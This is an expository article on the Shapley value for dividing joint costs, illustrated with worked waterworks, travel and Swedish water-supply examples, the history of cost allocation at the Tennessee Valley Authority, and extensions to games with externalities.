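# The Shapley value as a rule for sharing joint costs

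## What it means to share a joint cost

The Shapley value divides a cost that several parties incur together. Each party pays the extra cost it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation. Economists and engineers have since applied it to water systems and airport runways, and others have proposed it for the internal accounts of large firms.

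A joint cost is one that several users cause together and that nobody can trace to any one of them. When a dam both controls floods and generates electricity, for example, the same wall serves both purposes. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, finds the same difficulty in telephone and electricity pricing, in the overheads that a company spreads over its divisions, and in the travel bill of a lecturer with several hosts. These costs are hard to divide because the charges must add up to the cost exactly, yet there is no objective basis for attributing it to particular users. Some rule is needed to divide the cost, and the obvious ones fail in ways that a small example shows.

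### Three towns and a waterworks

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, imagine three neighboring towns, A, B and C. Each needs a fixed amount of water a year. A town can build its own supply or go in with one or both of the others, and a larger plant delivers water more cheaply than several small ones. The annual costs, in millions of dollars, are these:

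| Group served | Cheapest arrangement | Cost | Saving over separate supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | own plant | 6.5 | – |
| B | own plant | 4.2 | – |
| C | own plant | 1.5 | – |
| A and B | joint plant | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| A and C | two separate plants | 8.0 | 0 |
| B and C | joint plant | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | joint plant | 10.6 | 1.6 |

The towns are what game theorists call *players*, the parties or items among which the cost is divided. A player can also be one purpose of a dam or a single aircraft landing. A *group*, or "coalition" in game theory, is any set of players, from one town up to all three. The *cost function* c(S) gives the least cost of serving the members of group S independently of everyone else. This is the group's *stand-alone cost*, whether the group has one member or several. Here, c(AB) is 10.3 and c(ABC) is 10.6.

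The word "least" matters in that definition because the cheapest way to supply a group of towns may not be a shared plant. Towns A and C lie on either side of B, so one plant serving only those two would be expensive. The cheapest way to supply them is with two separate plants, at 6.5 plus 1.5, so c(AC) is 8.0.

That convention also guarantees a useful property. Take any two groups with no member in common. The ways of serving them together include serving them apart, so the combined cost can never exceed the sum of the two separate costs:

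c(S) + c(T) ≥ c(S and T together).

A cost function with this property is *subadditive*. Subadditivity means that cooperation never raises the total cost, but it doesn't determine how much cooperation saves. A and C, for example, save nothing by cooperating without B.

The example also treats the quantity of water as fixed, so each town either gets its target amount or stays out. Young and colleagues count this as an advantage because planners then don't have to estimate how much water people would buy at every possible price. They add that the method still assumes somebody has chosen the right scale for the project, which takes some knowledge of demand. The table also requires cost figures for waterworks that will never exist, which make up six of its seven entries if the towns build the joint plant.

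### Charges that miss the total

Suppose first that each town pays its stand-alone cost. The charges are 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars, which add up to 12.2 million. The plant costs 10.6 million, so the towns overpay by 1.6 million. That surplus is what they saved by cooperating, and they still have to decide who gets it.

An economist's instinct runs the other way: charge each user the extra cost of serving that user. This is the *incremental cost*, the difference between what a group costs with the player and what it costs without, or c(S with i) − c(S) for a player i joining a group S. Many authors call it marginal cost, though here the margin is a whole town and not one more gallon. The usual version of the charge treats every town as the last to join:

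- A pays 10.6 − 5.3 = 5.3.
- B pays 10.6 − 8.0 = 2.6.
- C pays 10.6 − 10.3 = 0.3.

These charges raise only 8.2 million dollars, which leaves 2.4 million of the bill uncovered. They fall short because each town pays as though the others had already covered the expense of getting started. C is small, so adding it to a plant that A and B already share costs almost nothing, and C pays almost nothing. A's charge is likewise calculated as though B and C already had a plant, and B's as though A and C did.

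Young and colleagues still regard the last-in charge as a fair minimum. If B paid less than 2.6 million dollars, A and C would pay more than the 8.0 million it costs to serve them without B, and so would be subsidizing B. The stand-alone cost is a natural maximum, because a town charged more than that would do better to leave. Many divisions of the 10.6 million dollars satisfy both limits, so the limits alone don't determine what each town pays.

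When prices fail to cover costs, economists' standard remedy is Ramsey pricing, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. It sets prices to maximize a measure of economic efficiency, such as consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay), subject to breaking even. The planner therefore needs to know how demand responds to price. Young and colleagues point out that this information often does not exist for water, which may have no established market.

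The shortfall in the three-town case follows from concavity, a property stronger than subadditivity. A cost function is *concave*, or submodular, when a player's incremental cost never rises as the group it joins grows. Town B adds 4.2 on its own, 3.8 when it joins either neighbor, and 2.6 when it joins both. Town C adds 1.5 alone or after A, 1.1 after B, and 0.3 after both. Town A's incremental cost falls from 6.5 alone to 5.3 after both.

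When costs are concave, the total bill lies between the sum of the last-in charges and the sum of the stand-alone charges. If the towns join one at a time, the incremental costs they add sum to the full 10.6. Each town adds at least as much as it would if it joined last, so the last-in charges cannot sum to more than the total. Each town also adds no more than its stand-alone cost, so the stand-alone charges cannot sum to less than the total.

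Subadditivity ensures that cooperation never raises the total cost, but it doesn't ensure that the incremental cost keeps falling as more players join. Young gives an example with three identical players, in which serving one costs 6, serving any two costs 7, and serving all three costs 11. Cooperation always saves money, yet the second player adds 1 to the cost and the third adds 4. Charging each player the 4 they would add by joining last collects 12, which is more than the total cost of 11.

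This also happens in practice. Young notes that the cost per acre-foot of water stored behind a dam typically falls as the dam gets higher, up to some critical height, and then rises. Young and colleagues suspect that in joint projects the more common pattern is for savings to grow faster and faster with the first few participants and then more slowly, which means that the incremental cost likewise falls and then rises. They add that a fair division is considerably harder to justify in such cases.

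### Simple splits, and the order of joining

A planner could instead divide the 10.6 million by a simple rule. Equal shares come to about 3.5 million each, more than double what C would pay for its own plant. Young and colleagues try dividing by population and then by water use. Both methods charge A more than its stand-alone cost of 6.5 million, and dividing by water use charges it even more than dividing by population. Young and colleagues grant that such rules are practical because people seldom argue over a head count, but a head count contains no information about what the towns could do without each other.

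Charging every town the same fraction of its stand-alone cost, about 87 percent, looks more promising, because the payments cover the total cost and no town pays more than it would alone. A saves about 0.85 million dollars, B about 0.55 million and C about 0.20 million. But the table shows that A and C save nothing without B, so every dollar of savings depends on B's taking part. A rule that uses only the stand-alone costs and the total can't account for B's position in the middle, because it ignores the costs for pairs of towns.

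Charging by order of arrival does use the pairs. Young describes it as a sign-up: the players commit themselves one after another, and each pays its incremental cost at the moment of signing. If the order is A, B, C, then A pays 6.5, B pays 10.3 − 6.5 = 3.8, and C pays 10.6 − 10.3 = 0.3. The total is 10.6, and that is no accident. Written out, the three charges are

c(A) + [c(AB) − c(A)] + [c(ABC) − c(AB)],

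where everything cancels except c(ABC). The same cancellation happens for any order and any number of players, so this method always achieves *full cost recovery*: the charges add up exactly to the total cost.

The defect of this rule is that a town's bill depends on when it signs. If the towns sign in the reverse order, C, B, A, then C pays 1.5, B again pays 3.8, and A pays 5.3. C's bill is five times what it was, although the pipes, the water and the towns are the same. B's bill also varies in other orders, from 4.2 if it signs first to 2.6 if it signs last. Each town does best by holding out until the others have committed themselves, which is an awkward incentive for a project that needs all three.

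The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging each player's incremental cost over all possible orders, treated as equally likely. The charges here are about 6.03 million dollars for A, 3.53 million for B and 1.03 million for C. Compared with going alone, B now saves the most, about 0.67 million, while A and C save about 0.47 million each.

The participants do not actually have to sign up one at a time. In Young's version, each charge is what a rational participant would expect to pay before knowing their place in the order. The average can also be justified without this story, as a way to avoid favoring any place in the order. The arithmetic is the same, but someone who rejects the first justification may still find the second persuasive.

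### From the Tennessee Valley to the company accounts

The practical problem of sharing joint costs is older than the Shapley value. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, and gave it dams that served several purposes. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* still requires the TVA's board to determine how much of the value or cost of its properties to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defense and power. The board's findings become final once the president approves them. A 1935 amendment made it policy to sell surplus power at rates that bring in more than the power costs to produce, so charging more of the joint cost to navigation left less for electricity customers to cover.

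The Authority considered many methods and published its principles in its first allocation report in 1938. By the time of a later survey, *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, it had issued seven such reports, the most recent covering sixteen multipurpose projects. Young recounts that the Authority's official position in 1938 was that the division rested on judgment and not on any single mathematical formula. Joseph Ransmeier, whose 1942 study of the Authority is the main record of the debate, compared pure judgment to a "trance method" of valuing utilities. He also thought the description was inaccurate, because by his account the Authority had used a formula and then rounded off the results.

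That formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin. After further refinement it became the separable costs, remaining benefits method, or SCRB, which civil engineers still learned from textbooks when Young was writing. It starts with the last-in charges and divides the remaining cost by a second formula. Ransmeier proposed two tests for any method. No purpose should be charged more than it would cost to achieve that purpose at its own site, and no combination of purposes should be charged more than a separate project for that combination would cost. Game theorists later arrived at the same requirement by different reasoning and called it the core.

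Shapley's 1953 paper came from outside this debate. It dealt with the games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had described in 1944, in which players can form groups and each group can secure a certain amount for itself. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) defines the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in such a game. The same calculation divides costs when the amount each group can win is replaced by the amount it must pay.

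The economist Martin Shubik applied the idea to accounting in his 1962 paper *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing*. The paper starts with the manager's problem of rewarding people according to the value of their decisions to the organization. Cost accounts supply much of the information for this, so a poor convention for assigning joint costs can make a good decision look bad. Shubik proposed treating the conditions from which Shapley had derived the value as accounting conventions. The decisions he had in mind included whether to close a department, drop a product line, merge two divisions or make a major investment.

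Some writers on accounting held that no division of joint costs has an economic justification, and an economist trained to think about margins may well ask why anyone divides them. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, answered that this objection is persuasive only if the objector has a better alternative for the purpose at hand that a firm could actually use. He also argued that the Shapley value fits with how economists think, calling it "the combinatoric version of marginal analysis" because it measures a player's contribution at every possible margin instead of at one.

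Firms were slow to adopt the Shapley value. Young's volume cites a 1981 study in which 80 percent of the companies surveyed spread some of their management and service costs over their divisions, but also reports that the methods in the theoretical literature had so far had little effect on how accountants did this. Shubik later thought he had put too little stress in 1962 on the work of deciding, before applying the formula, who the players in a particular firm are and what each combination of them would cost.

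## Choosing the players and defining what each group would cost

Young's example of a lecturer's travel bill shows how much these early decisions matter. A mathematician flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago, at a total cost of $540. Visiting only New York would cost $120, only Boston $180 and only Chicago $420. New York and Boston together would cost $180, New York and Chicago $480, and Boston and Chicago $510. The mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago. Young asks whether the players are the sponsors, the lectures or even the minutes of lecture time, and answers that it depends on the context.

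### Three sponsors or six lectures

The choice moves money between the cities, although no fare changes. With the three sponsors as players, New York pays $60, Boston $105 and Chicago $375. With the six lectures as players, the charges come to $52 for New York, $123 for Boston and $365 for Chicago. Both sets of figures are averages of the same incremental costs, but the averages give different weight to each order:

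| Order in which the cities join | New York adds | Boston adds | Chicago adds | Chance, sponsors as players | Chance, lectures as players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Boston, Chicago | 120 | 60 | 360 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| New York, Chicago, Boston | 120 | 60 | 360 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Boston, New York, Chicago | 0 | 180 | 360 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Boston, Chicago, New York | 30 | 180 | 330 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
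| Chicago, New York, Boston | 60 | 60 | 420 | 1/6 | 1/15 |
| Chicago, Boston, New York | 30 | 90 | 420 | 1/6 | 1/10 |

Six lectures can join in 720 orders. Only the first lecture in each city adds to the fare, because another lecture in the same city needs no extra flight. What each city adds therefore depends only on the order in which the cities first appear, and there are six such orders. They are equally likely when the players are sponsors. When the players are lectures, Boston comes first half the time, since it has three of the six lectures. New York then comes second two times out of three, because it has two of the three lectures outside Boston. The order Boston, New York, Chicago therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

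Boston pays more when the players are lectures than when they are sponsors, because it is more often first, and the first city pays its full stand-alone fare. New York's bill falls even though it hosts two lectures, because it joins after Boston more often than before, and a stop in New York adds nothing to the cost of a trip that so far includes only Boston. Chicago is seldom first, the position in which it pays its highest charge, $420.

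Using smaller units as players doesn't necessarily change the shares again. If every lecture lasts an hour and each minute becomes a player, the cities still have players in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1 and pay the same as before. If the lecturer instead spent two hours in each city, treating each minute as a player would give the same shares as treating each sponsor as one.

A planner can also keep the sponsors as players and weight each by its number of lectures, which produces the same $52, $123 and $365. Shapley introduced a weighted version of his value in 1953 and returned to it in 1981 with cost allocation in mind. Dehez (2011), in *Allocation of fixed costs*, proved that the weighted value is the only rule that allocates additional fixed costs fairly, meaning that only the players concerned contribute, in proportion to their weights. If a travel agent charged a $90 booking fee for any trip,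 the sponsors would each pay $30 of it without weights, but $30, $45 and $15 when weighted by lectures.

Shubik describes Shapley's proposal for a consultant who visits several divisions of a firm, which splits the travel cost by the weighted Shapley value, with days worked as the weights. Shapley divided his own expenses this way for a trip to a cost allocation conference and to Yale, and both hosts accepted the bill. Shubik doubted that the method would work in general between separate institutions, since nothing would stop a consultant from billing both for the same flight.

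When choosing the unit, it helps to ask which items should be charged the same amount unless their costs differ. Young says that planners must be clear about when two items are comparable in this sense. The sponsors are comparable if each host simply wanted a visit, but if the hosts were buying lectures, a sponsor of three lectures is hardly comparable to a sponsor of one. In the airport example, Young treats each landing as a player, so an airline with a thousand landings counts as a thousand players.

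### Merging players and splitting them again

Shubik points out that in a firm, general management decides how many players there are and has to settle who may propose merging two departments or dividing one. A merger can change the charges even if every cost stays the same.

If the New York and Boston sponsors merge into a single East Coast sponsor, their combined charge falls from $165 to $150, the average of the $180 cost of serving them alone and the $120 cost of adding them to the Chicago trip. Chicago's charge rises from $375 to $390 because the merger removes the orders in which Chicago joins between the other two. Chicago added an average of $345 in those orders, compared with $420 when it joined first and $360 when it joined last.

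Merging can also raise the bill of the players who merge. If towns A and B in the waterworks example merge, they pay 9.7 million dollars, about 0.13 million more than they paid separately. Town C added 1.3 million on average when it joined second, more than the 0.9 million average of its first-place and last-place costs. The merger removes the middle position, which lowers C's bill and raises the bill for A and B. A planner therefore can't assume that merging players leaves the bills unchanged or always favors those who merge.

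With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to cost, so planners merge players to keep the number manageable. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, 18 municipalities were considering a joint water supply. Treating each one as a player would have required 262,143 cost estimates, which Young and colleagues judged impractical and unrealistic. They sorted the municipalities into six units, which left 63 groups.

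The municipalities were grouped into units based on past associations, location, existing pipelines and the natural routes for new ones. Unit H consists of Helsingborg, Landskrona and Eslöv, which already shared the supply from the lake Ringsjön, plus Svalöv, which lay in the middle of the main route. Lund forms a unit by itself, while unit A in the north contains five municipalities. Each unit takes one place in the order of joining, although their populations differ greatly. Unit M, which includes Malmö, had about 287,000 people, and unit K had about 27,000.

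After charging the six units, a planner would still have to divide each unit's bill among its municipalities. Young and colleagues suggest using a similar method within each unit, but warn that the result may differ from treating all 18 municipalities separately. To see why, suppose A and B in the waterworks example form one unit, which owes 9.7 million dollars. Alone they would pay 6.5 and 4.2 million, or 10.7 million in total, so the unit saves 1.0 million, which the two towns split equally.

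| Town | All three towns as players | A and B merged, then split |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.03 | 6.0 |
| B | 3.53 | 3.7 |
| C | 1.03 | 0.9 |

Once A and B form a unit, the two-stage calculation does not use the cost of serving A with C or B with C. B therefore loses the advantage of lying between the other two and pays about 0.17 million more. The problem is likely to be smaller when the members of a unit have similar opportunities outside it. This is a reason to base units on existing pipelines and geography, as in the Skåne study, rather than on administrative boundaries, which may be unrelated to the costs.

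### What to count as a cost

Even with the players fixed, c(S) depends on the period and the alternatives that planners consider. The Skåne municipalities were planning an 80-kilometer tunnel to a lake outside the region, but nobody expected it to affect supply before the late 1980s. Young and colleagues studied the years from 1970 to 1980, so their cost function leaves out the tunnel. It compares only conventional options, such as larger pipelines and more groundwater, for meeting the demand that forecasters in 1970 had predicted for 1980.

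The researchers then had to keep the quality of service the same for every group, because comparing the costs of two supplies is misleading if one delivers cleaner water or higher pressure. They assumed equal water quality everywhere and included the cost of treating the water at its source. They also assumed that the pressure at each delivery point did not depend on how the water got there.

A *direct cost* is one that a single player incurs whatever the others do. For example, each Swedish municipality needs local water mains whether it gets its water jointly or separately. Planners may leave the cost of the mains out of the cost function and bill it to the municipality, or include it and let the formula divide the larger total. With the Shapley value, the municipality pays the same either way.

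To see this, add a direct cost k to every group that contains player i. For any group S that i might join,

new incremental cost of i = c(S with i) + k − c(S) = old incremental cost of i + k.

That player's average over all orders therefore rises by k. When any other player joins, k is in the cost both before and after or in neither, so it doesn't affect that other player's share. If the lecturer spends $25 on taxis in Boston, the Boston sponsor owes $130 whether the taxis are billed separately, on top of its $105 share, or included in the joint cost. New York and Chicago pay the same as before.

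Young calls this property covariance. It also means that converting all costs into another currency converts the charges at the same rate. Other rules lack the property. If the sponsors divided the fare in proportion to their stand-alone costs, Boston would pay $135 plus $25 for its taxis. If the taxis were included in the joint account, Boston's total would drop from $160 to about $155 and the other sponsors would make up the difference, so Boston would have a reason to argue for including them. Young and colleagues found that the SCRB method also sometimes depends on how direct costs are treated.

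The result holds only if the cost is the same for every group. Some Swedish municipalities had to pump the water they received up to a reservoir before distributing it, and how much pumping they needed depended on the pressure at the end of the regional pipeline. If one supply arrangement delivers water at lower pressure than another, part of the pumping cost depends on the group and belongs in the cost function. The Skåne researchers assumed equal pressure, which allowed them to leave local distribution out of the cost function.

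**Costs or savings.** For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the players share the costs or the savings. Define the saving of a group as

v(S) = sum of its members' stand-alone costs − c(S).

When player i joins a group S, the saving rises by c(i) minus i's incremental cost. Averaged over all orders, i's share of the savings is c(i) minus its Shapley charge. The lecture sponsors save $180 by combining their trips, and the Shapley value gives New York $60, Boston $75 and Chicago $45. Subtracting these amounts from the separate fares again gives charges of $60, $105 and $375. Young generally prefers to work with costs because planners usually know them, whereas benefits are often guesswork and easier to manipulate.

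A group's cost can depend a good deal on how the analysis treats assets that players already own. Lund lies close to both of the region's main lakes but owned neither supply system. Supplying it alone would have cost more than twice as much per cubic meter as supplying unit H, which owned the Ringsjön system. Unit M owned the Vombsjön system, which had less spare capacity, so adding a partner to M generally cost more than adding one to H. These differences entered the cost function because Young and colleagues credited each owner with its own lake system. Treating the lakes as the region's common property would have given Lund a lower stand-alone cost and the owners a weaker position.

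The least-cost definition assumes that a group may split up, as towns A and C do in the waterworks example. In Skåne, nine of the fifteen possible pairs of units had nothing to gain from a joint system. For units A and K, for example, the table lists 32.86 million Swedish crowns, which is the sum of their separate costs, 21.95 million and 10.91 million.

That assumption also affects players outside the group. In the waterworks example, suppose a rule required A and C to build a single plant if they cooperated, at a cost of 9.0 million dollars instead of the 8.0 million for separate plants. Nobody intends to build that plant, and the plant for all three towns would still cost 10.6 million. But adding B to A and C would now cost only 1.6 million instead of 2.6 million, so B's charge would fall from 3.53 to 3.20 million, and A and C would each pay 0.17 million more.

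Sometimes the whole project should be split into smaller ones. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three users who need 1, 2 and 3 units of a product. A plant that makes q units costs 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. Sharing a plant saves the fixed cost of 2, but each additional unit costs more than the one before. One plant for everybody costs 19.4, while two plants, one for the first two users and one for the third, cost 18.7 in total.

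For the single plant, the Shapley value charges the third user about 9.37, slightly more than the 9.35 it would pay alone. If the planner builds two plants and uses the lower total cost in the calculation, each user's charge falls by about 0.23, and the third pays 9.13.

Béal and colleagues distinguish two ways of correcting the cost function. A planner can replace every group's cost with the cost of its cheapest arrangement, which is the convention in the Skåne study. Or the planner can correct only the total for all the players, which divides the extra saving equally among them. The methods agree in the three-user example because no smaller group there gains by splitting. They differ in the waterworks example with the rule on A and C, where the first method corrects the 9.0 million to 8.0 million and the second leaves it unchanged.

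A planner should also check whether cooperation itself costs money. Shubik notes that setting up a group may be expensive and that merging departments can add significant administrative costs. He and Shapley had suggested an approximate way to charge every group for the cost of organizing it. Once these charges are included, a group may no longer save anything by cooperating.

### When outsiders change the cost

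So far each group's cost has depended only on its own members. Shubik's main criticism of the cost function applies when that cost also depends on people outside the group. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined what a group could win by assuming that everyone else would try to hold it to as little as possible. That makes sense when one side's gain is the other side's loss. In other situations, it means expecting people to carry out threats when doing so would be foolish.

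In Shubik's example, two players can obtain 10 together. Player 1 can hold player 2 to zero, but only by losing 1,000. If both follow their own interests, player 1 gets zero and player 2 gets 10. But the standard calculation records that each player can secure zero alone, so it treats them identically and the Shapley value gives each of them 5. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed an alternative in which opposing groups try to maximize the difference between their payoffs. This accounts for the loss a threat would cause the side making it.

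Shapley and Shubik called a situation a "c-game" if the standard function describes it adequately. Their main example was a market in which the worst a group of traders can do to the others is refuse to trade. The waterworks is also a c-game as long as each town draws on its own source, because a town that leaves does not make water more expensive for the rest.

Now suppose instead that two towns, A and B, pump from the same aquifer. Pumping by one lowers the water table, so the other has to drill deeper. A joint wellfield costs 12 million dollars. If the other town does not pump, A can supply itself for 6 million and B for 9 million. If the other town does pump, each has to spend 10 million. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of the stand-alone cost and the last-in cost:

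- Other town not pumping: A pays (6 + 12 − 9)/2 = 4.5 and B pays 7.5.
- Other town pumping: A pays (10 + 12 − 10)/2 = 6 and B pays 6.

The wells, the joint cost and the formula are the same in both calculations, yet A's bill differs by a third. The usual instruction to cost each group "independently of the others" doesn't settle which figures to use. If both towns need water and have no other source, both will pump if talks fail, so the second calculation gives the costs each would face. The first would suit a different purpose, such as charging each town for the cost of meeting its needs from an undisturbed aquifer.

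Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, treat this as a question of who acts first. They assume that outsiders pursue their own interests rather than try to harm the group. When one group's actions reduce another's options, as with the aquifer, a group does best by acting before the outsiders and worst by acting after them. When outsiders' actions widen a group's options, acting first is the pessimistic case. Acting last is often the optimistic case, but a group may do better if some of its members act before the outsiders to influence what they choose.

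In a queue, the Shapley value depends on whether each person's stand-alone cost assumes being served before or after the others. Suppose two people each need a machine for one hour, and each hour until their job is done costs the first person $10 and the second $4. The cheapest order serves the first person first and costs $10 + 2 × $4 = $18. If the stand-alone costs assume being served before the other person, the Shapley shares are $12 and $6. If they assume being served after, the shares are $15 and $3. Since the first person's own hour costs $10, they pay the second person $2 in the first case and $5 in the second. Economists have proposed both rules for queues, and Atay and Trudeau trace the difference to this assumption.

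In other settings the law may suggest an answer. One doctrine for international rivers lets a country use any water that flows through its location, while another gives it rights to the water that enters the river on its own territory. Atay and Trudeau show that the first doctrine matches the optimistic assumption, in which a group takes its water before anyone else. The second gives a group less than that, but more than it could get by taking its water last.

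The Shapley value is sometimes the same whether a group's cost is defined by serving it first or after everyone else. The optimistic and pessimistic versions are *dual* if, for every possible group, the cost of serving it first plus the cost of then serving everyone else equals the joint cost. Reversing the order of joining then turns the incremental costs of one version into those of the other, and since the Shapley value averages over all orders, both versions give the same charges. A runway meets this condition. Small aircraft pay for a short runway and large ones for the extension if the small ones come first, whereas large aircraft pay for the whole length and small ones add nothing if the order is reversed. The aquifer example doesn't meet the condition, because serving A first and B second costs 6 + 10, or 16 million dollars, while the joint cost is 12 million.

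With three or more players, a group's cost may also depend on whether the players outside it cooperate. Suppose a third town, C, joins the aquifer example. Supplying A alone might cost 10 million dollars if B and C pump from separate wells, but 8 million if they share one. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the *partition function* for such cases in 1963. It assigns each group a cost for every way the remaining players could divide into groups. Three players then require ten cost figures instead of seven, and Skåne's six units would require 674 instead of 63.

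Shubik suggested reducing the partition function to two ordinary functions. The upper one gives each group's best result over all arrangements of the outsiders, and the lower one gives its worst. For costs, the best result is the lowest figure, so town A's stand-alone cost would be 8 million dollars in the upper function and 10 million in the lower. A joins first in a third of the orders, so using 10 million instead of 8 million raises its charge by about 0.67 million and lowers those of B and C by about 0.33 million each, if nothing else changes. Calculating both versions shows how much the charges depend on the assumption about outsiders. Shubik warned, however, that in either version cooperation may no longer always save money.

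A planner who wants a single set of charges can attach probabilities to the arrangements. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) each group holds its own probabilities for how the outsiders will organize. A better-known extension of the Shapley value uses fixed probabilities. Feldman introduced it in 1996, and Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein later derived it from a set of axioms. It first replaces each group's cost by an average over the outsiders' possible arrangements and then applies the ordinary Shapley formula. As Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, set it out, if n players include a group of s, an arrangement of the others into groups of sizes b₁, b₂ and so on has probability

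(b₁ − 1)! × (b₂ − 1)! × … / (n − s)!

These probabilities result when outsiders arrive one at a time and each is equally likely to stay alone or to join any one of the earlier arrivals. Two outsiders cooperate with probability 1/2, so town A's stand-alone cost becomes 9 million dollars. Three outsiders all cooperate with probability 1/3 and all stay separate with probability 1/6. Each of the three ways of pairing two of them and leaving the third alone also has probability 1/6.

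Other extensions assume a single arrangement of the outsiders. *Steady Marginality* (2011) describes two extremes. The "externality-free" value assumes that the outsiders all stay separate, and McQuillin's value assumes that they all join together. Casajus and colleagues cite nine papers that introduce different solutions or families of solutions. They favor the averaging method because it preserves a fairness property of the ordinary Shapley value, under which either of two players leaving changes the other's payoff by the same amount. But this property does not make the method's probabilities a good forecast. If B and C already share a pipeline, a planner has little reason to assume that they are equally likely to cooperate or stay separate.

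Shapley's own axioms do not determine which extension to use either. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) proves that his four original conditions lead to a single rule once a player's incremental contribution is defined for cases where outsiders affect a group's cost. Different definitions lead to different rules, each of which satisfies the four conditions under its own definition.

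## Computing the shares from incremental costs

Once a planner has chosen the players and estimated the cost of serving each group of them, the Shapley value can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Three towns can do this by hand. Twenty players need a computer and about a million cost figures. For a hundred players, an exact calculation is infeasible unless the costs follow a pattern that simplifies it.

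### All six orders

The three towns in the waterworks example can sign up in six orders. Young and colleagues work out what each town adds to the cost in each of them, in millions of dollars:

| Order of signing | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
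| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Total | 36.2 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| Total divided by 6 | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

Each row must add up to 10.6, which gives a quick check for arithmetic errors. A adds 6.5 in both orders that start with A and 5.3 in both orders that end with A, because its incremental cost depends on which towns have already signed, not on the order in which they signed. A planner can therefore skip listing the orders and count how often each group of towns comes before a given town.

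Suppose there are n players and the group S has s members, not including player i. The members of S can arrive in s! different sequences, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. Player i comes next, and the other n − s − 1 players can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences. So out of n! orders in all, s!(n − s − 1)! have exactly the members of S ahead of i. This gives the standard formula, in which the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty one:

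share of i = sum of [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [c(S with i) − c(S)].

For town A, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining B alone, 1/6 for joining C alone and 1/3 for joining both. The share is 6.5/3 + 6.1/6 + 6.5/6 + 5.3/3 = 6.033, as before.

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) also gives a version of the formula that is easier to use by hand. A player is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the number of players ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. For a given number, every group of that size is equally likely. The planner can therefore average the player's incremental costs within each group size and then average those averages. Town B adds 4.2 when it comes first, 3.8 on average when it joins one town, and 2.6 when it joins two, so its share is (4.2 +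 3.8 + 2.6)/3 = 3.533.

The same method works for Lund, one of the six units in the Skåne study. There are 32 groups that Lund could join, and the cost table of Young and colleagues gives these averages, in millions of Swedish crowns:

| Units already served | Possible groups | Average cost of adding Lund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.88 |
| 1 | 5 | 13.17 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.92 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.78 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.09 |
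| 5 | 1 | 6.40 |

The average of the last column is 10.37 million crowns, which is the share that Young and colleagues report for Lund. Listing every order would have taken 720 rows. The averages don't show how much the cost of adding Lund varies between groups of the same size. For example, adding Lund to units H and K costs 4.30 million, because H owns a lake system with spare capacity, while adding it to K and T costs the full 15.88 million.

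### Splitting each saving among the players who produce it

A different calculation gives the same shares and also shows where each saving comes from. It assigns every group a term of its own, which is the part of the group's cost that the terms of the smaller groups inside it leave unexplained. A single town's term is its stand-alone cost. The other terms in the waterworks example are:

- AB: 10.3 − 6.5 − 4.2 = −0.4
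- AC: 8.0 − 6.5 − 1.5 = 0
- BC: 5.3 − 4.2 − 1.5 = −0.4
- ABC: 10.6 − (6.5 + 4.2 + 1.5) − (−0.4 + 0 − 0.4) = −0.8

Game theorists call these terms *Harsanyi dividends*, after John Harsanyi. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the members of its group. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, state the rule as a sum over every group T that contains player i:

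share of i = sum of (term of T) / (number of players in T).

For the three towns, this gives

- A: 6.5 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 6.033
- B: 4.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 3.533
- C: 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 1.033

B saves more than its neighbors because it gets half of both pair savings, while A and C get half of one each.

The two methods agree because averaging over the orders divides each group's term equally among its members. The 0.4 million that A and B save together appears only when both have joined, so it lowers the incremental cost of whichever joins later. Each town joins later in half of the orders, so each receives half of the saving on average. In a group of t players, each is the last to join in 1/t of the orders, so each receives 1/t of the group's term on average.

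Terms can also be positive. In Young's example of three identical players, serving one costs 6, serving two costs 7 and serving all three costs 11. Each pair has a term of −5, and the three together have a term of +8. Cooperation among all three still saves 7 compared with serving each alone, but the pair terms add up to a saving of 15, and the +8 corrects for the difference. Each player pays 6 − 5 + 8/3 = 3.67, a third of 11.

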